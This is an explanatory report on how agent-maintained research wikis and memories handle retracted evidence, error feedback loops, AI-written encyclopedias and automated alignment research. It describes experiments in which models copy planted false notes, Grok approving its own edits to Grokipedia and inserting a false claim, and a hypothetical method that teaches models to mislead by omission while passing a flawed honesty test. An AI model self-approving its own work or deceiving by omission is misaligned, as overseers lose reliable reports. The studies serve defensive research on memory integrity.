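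Having the models reason briefly in writing raised the figure from 46.7% to 74.5%, while telling them to review the remaining evidence added less than nine points in the five models tested. The ten models were fairly small (4 to 32 billion parameters), and stronger ones may do better. But an agent that makes this mistake would delete the claim about training in general along with the claims about M.

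The agent may also never see the entries that need revising. In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) simulated an assistant that checks software before publishing it and remembers which items passed. Many sessions later, the user mentions that someone has revoked a security key. The software depends on that key through several steps, but the user names only the key. When its memory stored facts separately, the assistant published 62% of the items whose failure lay further up such a chain, each time relying on a record that was true when the assistant wrote it.

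When the memory also stored what each check had depended on, the figure fell to 0.3%. Discarding every stored result after any failure was just as safe but required 32% more checks. The method did much worse when the user described the dependencies in a different session from the check, letting through 9% to 22% of such items. An agent should therefore record an entry's support while it still has the evidence in front of it.

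In this system, a result that loses its support becomes "unsettled" rather than "false". Likewise, a retraction can remove the reason to believe that M works without showing that M fails.

### Support records written by the model

In *Keep Your Receipts*, Choudhary (2026) tested whether a language model can write the records that truth maintenance needs. The sources were the abstracts of 300 cancer papers, including 61 that journals had retracted. Claude Sonnet extracted 2,784 claims from them and merged entities 165 times. A program then inferred 21,373 further links using fixed rules, and the model wrote 59 summaries of groups of related entities.

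Whenever the model made a merge or wrote a summary, it also had to list the sets of source statements that would each be enough to support the result. Choudhary calls these lists receipts. Cleanup then applied de Kleer's rule, which took at most 21 milliseconds for the whole graph and needed no further model calls.

Choudhary tried two kinds of withdrawal, removing the 61 retracted papers and removing every statement that used a relation judged unsound. To measure the damage, Choudhary ran 300 keyword searches and counted a search as contaminated if its top ten results included an entry that should have been removed.

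Retracted papers contaminated 32.2% of queries before any cleanup. Current systems delete only the claims extracted directly from withdrawn sources, which lowered the share to 28.0%. When a relation was withdrawn, the same deletion had no effect, and 36.8% of queries remained contaminated. Most of the contamination was in inferred links and summaries, which this deletion does not remove.

### Checking the records

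A support record might be wrong, so Choudhary audited the records by removing the withdrawn evidence and asking the model five separate times whether it would still reach the entry from what remained. An entry counted as live if it got at least four yes answers and as dead if it got one or none. Choudhary treated entries with two or three as undecided and left them out of the scores.

In one case, the graph treated MAPK and ERK as the same thing, and the record listed a paper still in good standing as support for this merge. The model made the same merge in all five attempts. The record also listed surviving support for a summary about AIM2, but the model never reproduced that summary.

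The table compares the records with the audit for every merge and summary that a withdrawal affected. Choudhary later had the model rewrite the summaries with a separate record for each sentence, and the last two rows show the results.

| Entries | Withdrawn | Number affected | Agreed with audit | Kept dead content | Removed live content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merges | Papers | 21 | 68% | 21% | 11% |
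| Merges | Relation | 29 | 85% | 12% | 4% |
| Summaries, one record each | Papers | 7 | 33% | 67% | 0% |
| Summaries, one record each | Relation | 25 | 36% | 64% | 0% |
| Summary sentences, one record each | Papers | 62 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Summary sentences, one record each | Relation | 124 | 88% | 4% | 8% |

The summary records were wrong about two-thirds of the time, and every error kept content that should have been removed. The record format explains most of this. Suppose a summary has one sentence about M's effect and another about the rival's cost, each from a different paper. The summary's single record lists the two papers as alternatives, as if either one supported the whole text. If the paper on M is retracted, the paper on the rival remains, so the rule keeps both sentences.

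Choudhary also tried asking only for sets that support the entire summary. This stopped the leakage but required deleting almost every affected summary. With a separate record for each sentence, cleanup could keep 33 of the 35 affected summaries and delete only the sentences that had lost their support.

With sentence-level records, the model also wrote more and shorter summary sentences, going from 181 averaging 16 words to 857 averaging 7. Short statements are easier to check and remove, but a page full of them may not explain a topic well. A wiki could store a list of such statements for each page and generate the readable version from it, but it would then have to rewrite the page after each cleanup.

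### What the cleanup achieved

For the main results, Choudhary relied on the records for merges and inferred links but deleted every summary the withdrawal affected. In the audit, only one of the 28 summaries that could be classified was live, so the deletions lost little. The next table shows the share of queries that remained contaminated.

| Cleanup | Retracted papers | Unsound relation |
|---|---|---|
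| None | 32.2% | 36.8% |
| Delete directly extracted claims only | 28.0% | 36.8% |
| Trust every support record | 0.8% | 2.1% |
| Trust the records but delete affected summaries | 0.4% | 0.8% |

The final policy also preserved almost all the valid results. Searches returned 99.9% and 99.8% of what they would have found after a perfect cleanup, compared with 89% and 87% after ordinary deletion.

An even simpler rule, deleting every entry with any link to the withdrawn evidence, did nearly as well. It left no contaminated queries and lost at most 1.6 percentage points of valid results. Most of the improvement therefore came simply from tracing dependencies, and the alternative support sets mainly saved good entries from deletion.

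A small wiki could reasonably use the simpler rule of deleting every page that cites a retracted paper, then let its agent rewrite those pages from the remaining papers. The rule would work less well for pages that combine many sources. If the page on deception cites 50 papers, retracting any one of them would delete the whole page.

Choudhary estimates that having the model write the records cost about $0.30 for the whole graph, and that storing them instead of an ordinary list of sources added about 10% to the graph's size. The audit takes most of the effort, but an operator needs to run it only once for each combination of model, prompt and type of entry.

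### Why rebuilding doesn't isolate a source's effect

An operator could instead delete the retracted papers and have the agent rebuild the knowledge base, which removes what the agent extracted from them. In software, rebuilding is also a good way to find out what a change affected, because build systems produce the same output from the same input, as *MemShift* (2026) notes. A language model usually doesn't, so some differences between the old and new knowledge bases may be unrelated to the deleted papers.

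Choudhary built the graph twice from the same 300 abstracts and found 29,475 entries that appeared in only one version. If the two versions were about the same size, they shared about 40% of their entries. They had no summaries in common. Leaving out the 61 retracted papers changed 6,248 entries, about a fifth as many.

Anyone comparing the old graph with a rebuilt one would therefore see mostly random variation. If the entry about training in general disappeared, nobody could tell whether it had depended on the retracted paper or the model had worded things differently this time. The rebuilt graph could also contain new mistakes and lose corrections people made by hand.

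Much of the variation between the two builds arises because each extracted claim can be used in many inferences. The builds differed in 3,294 extracted claims but in 25,826 inferred links. A system that reuses the model's saved answers wherever the input hasn't changed would vary less, and a fully deterministic one wouldn't vary at all.

But saved answers can also cause errors. During Choudhary's study, the software stored a message about a usage limit as the model's answer to 1,123 prompts, so two builds extracted nothing. One of them was about to serve as the repeat build in this comparison, which would have made rebuilding look even less reliable than it was. A simple check that rejects an empty graph caught the error, which an audit of the model's reasoning would have missed.

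### How far the audit can be trusted

The samples are small. Only seven summaries depended on the retracted papers, and one of those was undecided, so the 67% error rate is four out of six. Choudhary ran ten more tests, each withdrawing a random tenth of the papers. Across these tests, the records wrongly kept 41% of 109 summaries and 18% of 238 merges. Summary records were still clearly worse than merge records, but their true error rate may be well below 67%.

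The pattern also held for 150 US Supreme Court opinions, where the cleanup policy was fixed in advance and contamination fell from 15.7% and 4.7% of queries to zero. But the size of the problem depended on the model. When Claude Opus 5.5 built the cancer graph, its summary records wrongly kept only 8% of affected summaries after the retractions, compared with 67% for Sonnet. Every model in the study came from Anthropic, and no graph covered more than 300 documents, so an operator using another company's model on a large base would have to repeat the audit.

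More fundamentally, the audit tests whether the model would repeat an entry, not whether the entry is true or whether the remaining sources support it. If the model learned about M during training, then even after the retraction it might conclude from unrelated papers that M works, and the audit would count the entry as live. The prompt also showed the model its earlier conclusion, which could have encouraged the model to repeat it.

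Choudhary tested that last possibility by hiding the conclusion. The results for summaries barely changed, but the models approved more merges, apparently because they judged from the names and what they already knew. A second model agreed with the original audit on more than 90% of decided entries, but it could share the same background knowledge. People could settle the question by comparing the affected entries with the surviving abstracts, but nobody has done this yet. The same audit determined which search results counted as contaminated, so the final 0.4% and 0.8% also depend on it.

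### Overwriting a claim or keeping it with a correction

Once the operator knows that an entry is wrong, the agent can either overwrite it or keep it with a correction attached. LLM Wiki v2 overwrites stale claims. Saboia Moreira and Sweet argue against this because, although overwriting makes the page clearer for current readers, it prevents later readers from learning from the mistake.

A page in one wiki dismissed a system design as too rigid to compete. Three weeks of experiments then showed that a modified version performed almost as well as the standard method. The page kept its original claim and gained a status note pointing to the new result, so a researcher about to reject the design for the same reason would see why that was wrong.

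Keeping a marked entry also helps readers who relied on the old claim. Someone who chose M last month because of the wiki needs to know that the evidence for it was retracted, and they won't learn that from a page that no longer mentions M. A wiki kept in Git saves the overwritten text, but only people who suspect a change will look for it. The marked entry can also keep the agent from finding another copy of the retracted paper and adding it as a new source.

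The argument for overwriting old claims is that they can mislead, especially when a search returns one without its correction. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, compared several ways of handling old claims in an agent's memory. Each of their 100 invented cases had six stored memories and one update, such as a user moving from Sydney to San Francisco. Some questions were about the present, some were about the past, and some were based on the false premise that the old fact was still true.

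| Treatment of old records | Present | Past | Outdated assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep them unmarked and search by similarity | 95% | 100% | 28% |
| Rewrite them in place | 100% | 42% | 47% |
| Keep them with a status and check the question's assumptions | 100% | 100% | 97% |

Rewriting records destroyed the information needed to answer questions about the past, and still failed on more than half of the questions with outdated assumptions. Keeping the old records unmarked did even worse on those questions. The combined system did much better, mainly because a separate step compared each question with the current and superseded records. Without that step, errors on the 100 questions with outdated assumptions rose from 3 to 50.

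The test was easy for that system because the researchers supplied the links between memories, which an agent would normally have to work out, and each store was so small that searches almost always returned the update. Tracing the effects of an update through those links made no statistically significant difference to the answers, though it could matter more in a large base. The results are still strong evidence against rewriting in place, because no later step can recover text that the store no longer holds.

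A retained claim needs a clear label. Gracia showed five models the original and officially corrected versions of 59 passages from EU law and asked which version applied. Without labels, the models chose the corrected version 53% of the time, little better than guessing, and the larger ones mostly picked whichever came second. When each version had its date and a label marking it as the original or the correction, the four larger models chose correctly 99% to 100% of the time, but the smallest, Mistral 7B, did so only 65% of the time.

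That test was easy because the label practically gave the answer, but a wiki can label retracted claims just as clearly for its agent. The label has to be next to the claim, because search tools often return a single passage. The entry on M could begin "Retracted in June 2026: one paper reported that M cut deceptive answers from 20% to 14%". Ordinary searches should rank the retracted claim below current ones, but searches about M's history should still find it.

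A knowledge base can keep an old claim without using it as evidence. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) proposes scoring AI research systems on how often they use retracted work as support without a warning, but not penalizing them for mentioning it as history. An operator could test a wiki the same way by querying it about methods from retracted papers.

Some information can't be kept even with a label, for example when a person has a legal right to have their data erased. The agent then has to delete the text from the current pages and the saved versions, and someone should check that the remaining sources support whatever the agent writes in its place. Choudhary's audit isn't enough for this, because a model that retains the erased fact could write it again.

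## Feedback loops between the base, its readers and later models

An erased claim can return because a model retains it or because somebody read it and passed it on. A user of the wiki may write "M reduces deception" in a blog post, another model may repeat the post, and the agent may then ingest that text as a new source. How far an error spreads depends largely on whether any of these readers checks it.

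### How often people check

Most people don't open the sources behind a machine-written answer. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) followed a panel of Google users. About 18% of their searches produced an AI Overview, a short generated answer with links to its sources, and 1% of visits to results pages with an overview led to a click on a cited source. People clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of these visits, compared with 15% when there was no overview. They also ended their browsing session more often when there was an overview (26% versus 16%).

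Part of that difference may come from the questions, since Google may show overviews more often for questions that a sentence can answer. Someone looking up a fact in passing also has less reason to check it than a researcher does. But a user study of chatbots, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), also found low rates of checking. ChatGPT's users checked the most, but they hovered over references only about 22% of the time and clicked on them about 12%. Satisfaction stayed high even for systems with less accurate references. Since people hover more often than they click, readers would probably check more claims in a wiki that shows the supporting passage in a pop-up than in one that only links to the paper.

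It is less clear whether people act on confidence labels. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) reports interviews with chatbot users about several designs, including pop-up excerpts and a count of the sources consulted. Such interviews can show which designs people like, but not what people do with a wrong answer when they are busy. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) also warns that explanations can lead people to rely on AI output even when it is wrong. An operator could test the effect of labels by showing them to a random half of readers and counting how often each half opens the source of a doubtful claim.

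### Whether models follow a wrong page

A model may repeat a wrong answer from a page even when it learned the right one in training. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, tested this with 36 facts from Wikidata, a public database, and planted false answers such as the wrong capital city. When every note the models retrieved gave the false answer, the models copied it 71% of the time for the facts they knew least well and 41% for the facts they knew best.

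A model's prior knowledge therefore helps, but not reliably. It helps least with a research base, because a model is unlikely to have learned the results of last month's papers. If the page on M lists 4% instead of 14%, the model has no remembered figure to compare it with.

Machine-written pages may also be easier for models to find. *When Generated Information Returns* (Liu, 2026) describes an earlier experiment that repeatedly added generated answers to a search collection, where they could displace human-written material in the rankings. Żatuchin's finding that models prefer machine-written descriptions is consistent with this, although those models were old. A wiki's page on M could rank above the paper it summarizes.

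### Three ways an error can return

| Loop | How the claim about M comes back | What the operator controls |
|---|---|---|
| Write-back | The agent saves an answer and later reads it as evidence | Nearly everything |
| Publication | Another system repeats the page, and the agent ingests the result | Which texts the base accepts as sources |
| Training | A later model learns the claim, then writes or checks pages | Little beyond the choice of model |

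Write-back is the shortest of these loops. *Circular Knowledge Corruption*, a note by a user of the LLM wiki pattern, describes how it goes wrong when the agent files its own articles in the folder of raw sources. The articles then have the same standing as papers, and the next round of writing treats them as evidence. The note has no data, but it sensibly recommends tagging every generated file, flagging facts that only other generated text supports, and occasionally rebuilding the wiki from the original sources alone.

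### A simple model of write-back

A short formula shows how errors can build up in this loop even if the agent rarely makes a new one:

e(next) = (1 − c)(w·e + n)

Here *e* is the share of claims that are wrong. In each round the agent rewrites the base, taking a share *w* of the content, including any errors, from existing pages and the rest from the original sources. Rewriting adds new errors at a rate *n*, and a check then corrects a share *c* of all errors.

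Suppose the agent inherits 90% of the content, adds errors at a rate of 2% and corrects nothing. A base that starts with no errors has 2% after one round. In the second round it keeps 90% of those and adds another 2%, for a total of 3.8%. The total keeps rising until the errors that drop out in each round equal the new ones. This happens at 20%, because 0.9 × 20% + 2% = 20%. In general, errors settle at:

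(1 − c)n ÷ (1 − (1 − c)w)

| Rounds | 90% inherited, no correction | 90% inherited, a fifth corrected | 50% inherited, no correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 8.2% | 4.6% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 13.0% | 5.5% | 4.0% |
| Settled | 20% | 5.7% | 4.0% |

An agent that is wrong only 2% of the time can therefore produce a base that is 20% wrong. A check that catches only one error in five reduces this to about 6%. Without any checking, going back to the papers for half of the content does slightly better than this (last column).

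The numbers are illustrative, and the formula makes several assumptions:

- **The rates never change.** In practice, *n* might rise as pages become longer and combine more papers.
- **Each inherited error remains one error.** If every wrong claim instead led to an average of 1.1 wrong claims in the next round, errors without correction would keep growing until they filled the base. With a fifth corrected, they would settle at about 13%.
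- **The check is equally good at finding every kind of error and never damages a correct claim.** If half of the new errors were of a kind that the checker always misses, those alone would settle at 10%.
- **The original sources are right.** The formula has no term for a false result that the agent copies accurately from a paper.

Some systems have a repair step that corresponds to *c*. *Retrieval as Reasoning* (2026) describes an agent-built wiki with an "Error Book". After each batch of pages, programs check for structural faults such as dead links, and a language model compares the content with the sources. The system then repairs the pages and adds a rule to future prompts to prevent the same mistake. These steps are meant to raise *c* and lower *n*.

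*WikiLoop* (2026) suggests how large *c* might be. It trained a model to patch agent-built wikis, and the patches reduced the share of unfaithful entries from 10.6% to 7.2%, a drop of about a third. If every round of the example included a repair this effective, errors would settle at about 3.5%. But *WikiLoop* measured the patches' effect on separate copies of a wiki, and later rounds might find fewer of the errors that remain.

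### When copying depends on what is already there

The formula also assumes that the agent's tendency to write something false doesn't depend on how many false entries it has just read. Chen and colleagues found that it does, and this changes the outcome.

The main experiment used a figure for an invented company, so that no model could already know the answer. The store began with ten notes, nine of which gave a value with one wrong digit. At each of 150 steps, a model read eight random notes, answered a plain question about the figure and added its answer to the store, which kept every note.

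In 220 runs with five models, the notes in the store usually ended up either mostly false or mostly true. More than half were false at the end of 173 runs, and fewer than a third were false at the end of 39. Only eight runs ended in between. Models were more likely to copy the false value when more of the notes they read contained it, so a few early wrong answers made later ones more likely, and a few early right answers made them less likely. In a simulation where the reader's chance of error was fixed, runs often ended in the middle.

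Stronger models did not escape. In a test of frontier models, 85% of runs ended mostly false, including all 20 with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Chen and colleagues then tried several ways to keep the store clean:

- **Adding verified notes.** In the first set of runs, 47% ended mostly false without any help. A fixed number of true notes reduced this to 20% when they all came at the start, 33% when they were spread evenly and 40% when they came at the end. The rates were different in a larger set of runs, but the order was the same. One true note changes a store of ten much more than a store of 150.
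- **Admitting only answers that agree with the majority.** This made things worse. It drove every model's store to about 99% false, because the majority was already wrong and the rule kept out the corrections.
- **Marking where each note came from.** The marks made no difference unless they were related to the truth. A label such as "written by the agent" didn't help, because the agent's own notes were right about as often as the ones it had read.

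These conditions are harsher than a research wiki's, which wouldn't normally start with nine false notes out of ten and has papers that the agent can reopen. How notes are retrieved also matters. In one setting, replacing random choice with a similarity search changed the share of runs that ended mostly false by 50 percentage points.

The result also depends on never deleting entries. Chen and colleagues point out that a store whose entries can be replaced may settle at a steady level of error, as the formula predicts. The formula therefore better describes wiki pages that the agent rewrites, while the experiment better describes saved answers that pile up. For both kinds of base, it makes sense to check the earliest pages most closely.

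*More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes between an error that affects what an agent does and one that influences the next summary the agent writes. Once an error has influenced a summary, deleting the original wrong entry does not by itself remove the error.

### What changes when a model uses the origin of a report

Marks fared badly in that experiment because they recorded who had written a note. A record of the observation behind a report is more useful, since it allows a reader to count that observation once. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, tested whether models can learn to do this. (This is a different team from the one that built the Large Knowledge Model.)

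Each test is a yes-or-no question, such as whether a valve is open. The prompt gives a starting probability, the past accuracy of each observer and a list of reports. The list might include a new measurement by Ava, followed by a report from Cleo, who read Ava's report and repeated it. Cleo's report adds no evidence, so the correct probability stays the same however many people repeat Ava's report.

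The researchers trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, with two methods. Ordinary training taught them the correct probability for each example separately. The new method also compared related examples, and penalized a model for changing its answer after only a repetition or for reacting differently to the same new measurement depending on how many repetitions came before it.

After eight repetitions, the models with ordinary training had moved by about one unit of log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds), enough to raise a probability of 65% to about 83%. With the new method, they moved by about 0.1, which would raise 65% to about 67%.

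A model could achieve this by ignoring all new reports, so the researchers also tested whether models distinguished a copied report from a new measurement with the same author and result. With ordinary training, models' responses to the two differed by only 3% to 7% of the correct amount. The new method raised this to 77% or 78%. Models trained either way had the full record of origin in the prompt, so providing the record was not enough without training the model to use it.

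The researchers then simulated a loop between a model and its users. In each of three rounds, the model receives its own answer back as a report, which one to three simulated people repeat. The number depends on the model's confidence and on the users' trust, which rises with that confidence. If trust starts at 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, one person repeats an answer of 55% and three repeat an answer of 95%. More confident answers are therefore repeated by more people, which can raise the model's confidence further.

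| Change in log-odds after three rounds without new evidence | Ordinary training | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1.33 | 0.38 |
| Phi-4-mini | 1.10 | 0.10 |

The new method also made both models more accurate when a real observation arrived. This is good evidence that tracking origins can weaken a feedback loop, but the method was tested only under favorable conditions. The people were simulated, every question had two possible answers, and the records of origin were always correct. The improvement in responding to new evidence was also much smaller, at 11% to 14%, when the starting probabilities and accuracy records differed from those in training.

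In a real base, an agent might label a reworded blog post about M as a new result, and the model would count the same experiment twice. If the agent labeled a replication as a copy, the model would discard good evidence. An operator who has reliable records may not need to give the model special training, because an ordinary program can group reports by experiment before they reach the model.

### AI-written encyclopedias that chatbots cite

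The second loop runs through the public web, and Grokipedia is its best-documented example. Elon Musk's company xAI launched the encyclopedia in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles written by its model, Grok. *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia* (Law, 2026), an analysis by the marketing-software company Ahrefs, found that AI assistants had cited Grokipedia about 356,000 times by March 2026. Most of the citations came from ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode.

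AI systems cited Wikipedia about 70 times as often as Grokipedia, so Grokipedia is still a minor source. But Law estimates that Wikipedia received 1,615 times as much traffic from search engines. AI systems therefore cited Grokipedia far more than Wikipedia relative to the size of each site's human audience. These are a vendor's estimates, and they don't show how many of the cited passages were wrong.

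Grokipedia's accuracy is mixed. *LLMpedia* (2026) reports that 79.1% of the Grokipedia claims checked were true, 1.8% were false, and almost a fifth could be neither confirmed nor refuted. The errors included articles that merged separate entities, such as one that confused a politician with a basketball player. Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, still credits it with finding details in obscure parts of the internet and thinks Wikipedia could learn from it.

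Grokipedia also isn't independent of Wikipedia. *What did Elon change?* (2025) found that Grokipedia articles published under Wikipedia's type of license were on average 90% similar to their Wikipedia counterparts. An agent that finds a claim in both encyclopedias may therefore count one source twice and become too confident in the claim.

Much of the editing is itself a feedback loop. CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reports that Grok submitted more than three-quarters of the suggested edits and also decided which to accept. It accepted about two-thirds of its own suggestions and 70% of those from people. When Grok reviewed its own suggestions, it could miss the same errors it had missed when writing them. In one case, it suggested adding that the Jeffrey Epstein files had never mentioned Musk, a day after the release of a batch that mentioned him several times.

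Editing on Grokipedia then stopped. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, examined 34,519 pages with suggested edits and found no decisions on those edits in the three months before August. They also compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after April 24 and found no changes to the text. The SpaceX page still lacked an adequate account of the company's June stock-market listing, although several users had submitted edits about it.

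The edit log was unreliable too. After an apparent mass rewrite in March, the log showed many accepted suggestions as rejected. On the page about the actress Prunella Scales, nine of ten approved edits appeared as rejected, even though the article seemed to include them. Anyone using the log to trace a sentence's origin would have reached the wrong conclusion.

Grokipedia resumed checking pages and processing suggestions in September, according to CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026). During the pause, a chatbot could cite a page that nobody was maintaining, and the person reading the answer would have had no sign of it.

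### Errors that return in cautious language

The Grokipedia cases show machine-written text reaching other systems, but not what happens to a false claim when later writers use that text. Liu tested this in simulated communities where models wrote short news articles from accurate and inaccurate accounts of 12 facts. Each community had two versions, which were the same for the first two rounds. After that, one version's input included its own previous articles, while the other's included more outside material instead. Both still received outside accounts, three-quarters of which were false.

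| Final articles, out of 96 | Outside material only | Own articles returned |
|---|---|---|
| Contain the complete false claim | 85 | 92 |
| Contain it without rejecting it | 70 | 74 |
| Endorse it | 22 | 14 |

Returning the articles made the writers more cautious but spread the false claim slightly further. In one example, the false claim was that a NASA briefing was in Houston instead of Washington. Later articles stopped endorsing this claim but still reported that most community posts placed the event in Houston, which was enough for the next writer to repeat it.

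The differences were modest, between four and eight articles out of 96, and varied between models and facts. A second model judged the same articles and found differences in the same directions. There was so much false material that most articles contained the claim in either version. Removing the false detail from earlier articles barely helped, because the writers could find it again in the outside accounts.

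Cautious wording can get an unsupported claim past a knowledge base's checks. The sentence "some sources report that M works across models" is true if a blog post says so, but it still spreads the claim. Liu suggests recording separately whether a text contains a claim, endorses it or rejects it. A research wiki can go further by requiring such sentences to name the experiment behind the report, and by leaving the claim out if there isn't one.

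### Training on generated text

In the third loop, published pages become training data for later models. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) reported in *Nature* that models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models degrade, which they called model collapse. Rare content disappears first, and over time the output becomes narrower and less like the original data.

Rare content can disappear by chance from one generation to the next. Suppose one text in 100 mentions that M failed on a second model, and each generation learns from 100 texts drawn at random from the previous generation's output. The chance that none of those 100 texts mentions the failure is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, later generations can't recover the fact, because it no longer appears in anything they learn from.

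The main objection to this experiment is that it largely replaced the original data in each generation, whereas in practice people keep old data and add to it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that replacing the data led to collapse, but keeping the original data alongside all the synthetic data prevented it. In their mathematical model, keeping all the data holds the error below a fixed limit however many generations follow. In the example, the original text about M's failure would remain available to every generation.

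*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob et al., 2024), however, argues that in a simplified setting, even 1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. The reply used a different standard, since a model can avoid getting steadily worse and still be worse than it would have been with clean data.

As of 2026, the two original results look compatible. Chen and colleagues describe collapse as avoidable if data accumulates or if something corrects the loop, and they accept the earlier findings under the assumptions behind those findings. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much generated text real training sets contain, how well developers filter it, and how much lost performance should count as collapse.

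For a research base, the reply supports Karpathy's rule that the agent must never change the raw sources. But in the formula, those sources reduce error only when the agent reads them instead of writing only from its own pages, because reading them lowers the inherited share.

One wiki is also far too small to make a large model collapse, so a more likely problem is that a model learns a false claim from it. Suppose the page on M enters a training set, and the operator later uses the resulting model to check the wiki. The model may accept the claim that "M works across models" because it learned this from that page. Gracia found that training data contains retracted papers without their retractions, which suggests that such claims can persist after they are corrected. The operator can reduce this risk by having the model judge each claim only against the stored passage.

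### Little evidence about long-term decay

There is very little evidence of how AI-maintained research wikis change over many months, because the formula and the experiments describe only what could happen. *A Research-Grade LLM Wiki Schema* (2026) reports a May 2026 search for long-term accounts of "wiki rot" that found two: one user's report on four months with an LLM wiki, and a critique without measurements.

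It proposes three measures that an operator could take from a wiki's logs, with provisional warning levels.

| Measure | What it tracks | Warning level |
|---|---|---|
| Page-coherence delta | How far a page's meaning has moved from its cited sources, using a numerical similarity score | A fall of more than 0.05 |
| Citation-orphan rate | The share of claims that don't trace to a stored source | More than 5% |
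| Ingest-revert ratio | The share of changes at ingestion that the next health check undoes | More than 20% |

The survey gives no measured values for these metrics, and each can miss errors. A similarity score would barely change if 14% became 4%. A claim can trace to a source that doesn't support it. A low ingest-revert ratio may mean that ingestion is accurate or that the health check misses errors.

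Work published since then has narrowed the gap but not closed it. *WikiLoop* compares entries before and after a repair, and Chen and colleagues follow an artificial store for 150 steps. The studies of Grokipedia cover months of real operation, but Grokipedia is a general encyclopedia, and the studies track its edits and activity rather than the accuracy of the same claims over time. The Longterm Wiki is closer in subject, but its two sets of source checks are only two months apart and may have been counted differently.

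In a simple study, an operator could draw 200 claims at random each month, have a person compare them with the original papers, and record whether each error was new or came from an older page. If the true error rate were 5%, a sample of that size would usually come within about three percentage points of it. Several months of results would show whether errors were rising and provide the first real estimates of how many errors a wiki inherits, adds and corrects.

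## What these errors mean for automated alignment research

AI companies may start to rely on agent-written knowledge in their safety work before anyone has such estimates. Alignment research studies how to make AI systems act as people intend and how to tell whether they do. In automated alignment research, AI agents do a growing share of this work, including writing code, running experiments and interpreting results. The agents need to know what earlier research found, and a shared knowledge base is an obvious place to look it up.

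### How much research AI already does

The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic, which estimates that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, 2026). Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, describes leading as making the more consequential decisions, such as which direction the research should take. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the estimate is for August 2026, and the share was under 1% in February. AI led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did none of it with full autonomy.

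Anthropic based these figures on about 15,000 model development tasks drawn from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents. Claude investigated how each type of task was done, and a separate Claude model graded how much of the work AI did. If Claude models tend to overrate Claude's contribution, the second model may not correct the first one's errors. The 26% covers AI research and development as a whole, so it doesn't show how much alignment research Claude led.

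*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI capabilities. According to this summary, Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributes 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models.

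Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A knowledge base that quotes METR's conclusions can't link them to the redacted evidence, so its provenance record should mark that evidence as unavailable.

Claude may also be getting better at research judgment, but one report of this shows how easily a summary can blur a result. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment on whether Claude could pick a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. It says Claude "matched the human's judgment" 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. An agent that ingested only this article couldn't tell whether the 64% counts better choices or agreement with the researcher. Claude was usually the better judge if it counts better choices, but if it counts agreement, the researcher might have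 been right in every disagreement.

### Where the knowledge base comes in

An agent might consult the base at several points in a project, and an error about method M would do different damage at each.

| Decision | Error in the base | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | The page lists M's effect on other models as settled | Nobody runs the experiment that would show M's limits |
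| Judging a method | The page leaves out "in one model, on one test" | A team trains a new model with M instead of a better method |
| Designing a test | The page on deception calls M's test a general measure of honesty | Later studies inherit the test's blind spots |
| Arguing that a system is safe | Three pages that repeat one paper look like three studies | The argument is more confident than the evidence allows |

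A question wrongly marked as settled can stay that way for a long time, because researchers may not run the experiments that would reveal the error. Funders who choose projects from an overview such as the Longterm Wiki could also pass over the question.

A bad test can do wider damage. Suppose M's test counts only false statements, and M teaches a model to mislead people by leaving things out. If the knowledge base recommends this test, agents will use it on other methods too, and any method that replaces lies with omissions will appear to work. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute expect this problem to grow once agents invent their own measures of alignment, because all later research that optimizes for a flawed measure inherits the flaw.

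Safety arguments can lose their qualifiers like any other text. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low. But METR finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A wiki page that recorded only the agreement would be accurate but would omit the part most relevant to the next model.

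### Why an error may cost more here

In many fields, later work exposes earlier mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light traveled through an invisible medium, the ether, until experiments and a better theory led physicists to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't rely on this process. If an overly optimistic safety assessment leads a company to release a dangerous system, the correction may come too late.

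Researchers also can't directly measure whether a powerful system would cause harm in real use, which is what they most want to know. Instead, they rely on evidence such as honesty tests, readings of a model's internal activity and experiments on weaker models, and judge how much it reveals about the real system. Capabilities work is usually faster to check, since a developer can train a model, run a benchmark and try again. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a similar comparison in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). A mistake in capabilities research may waste a training run, but developers might not get a chance to correct a mistake in the case for a system's safety.

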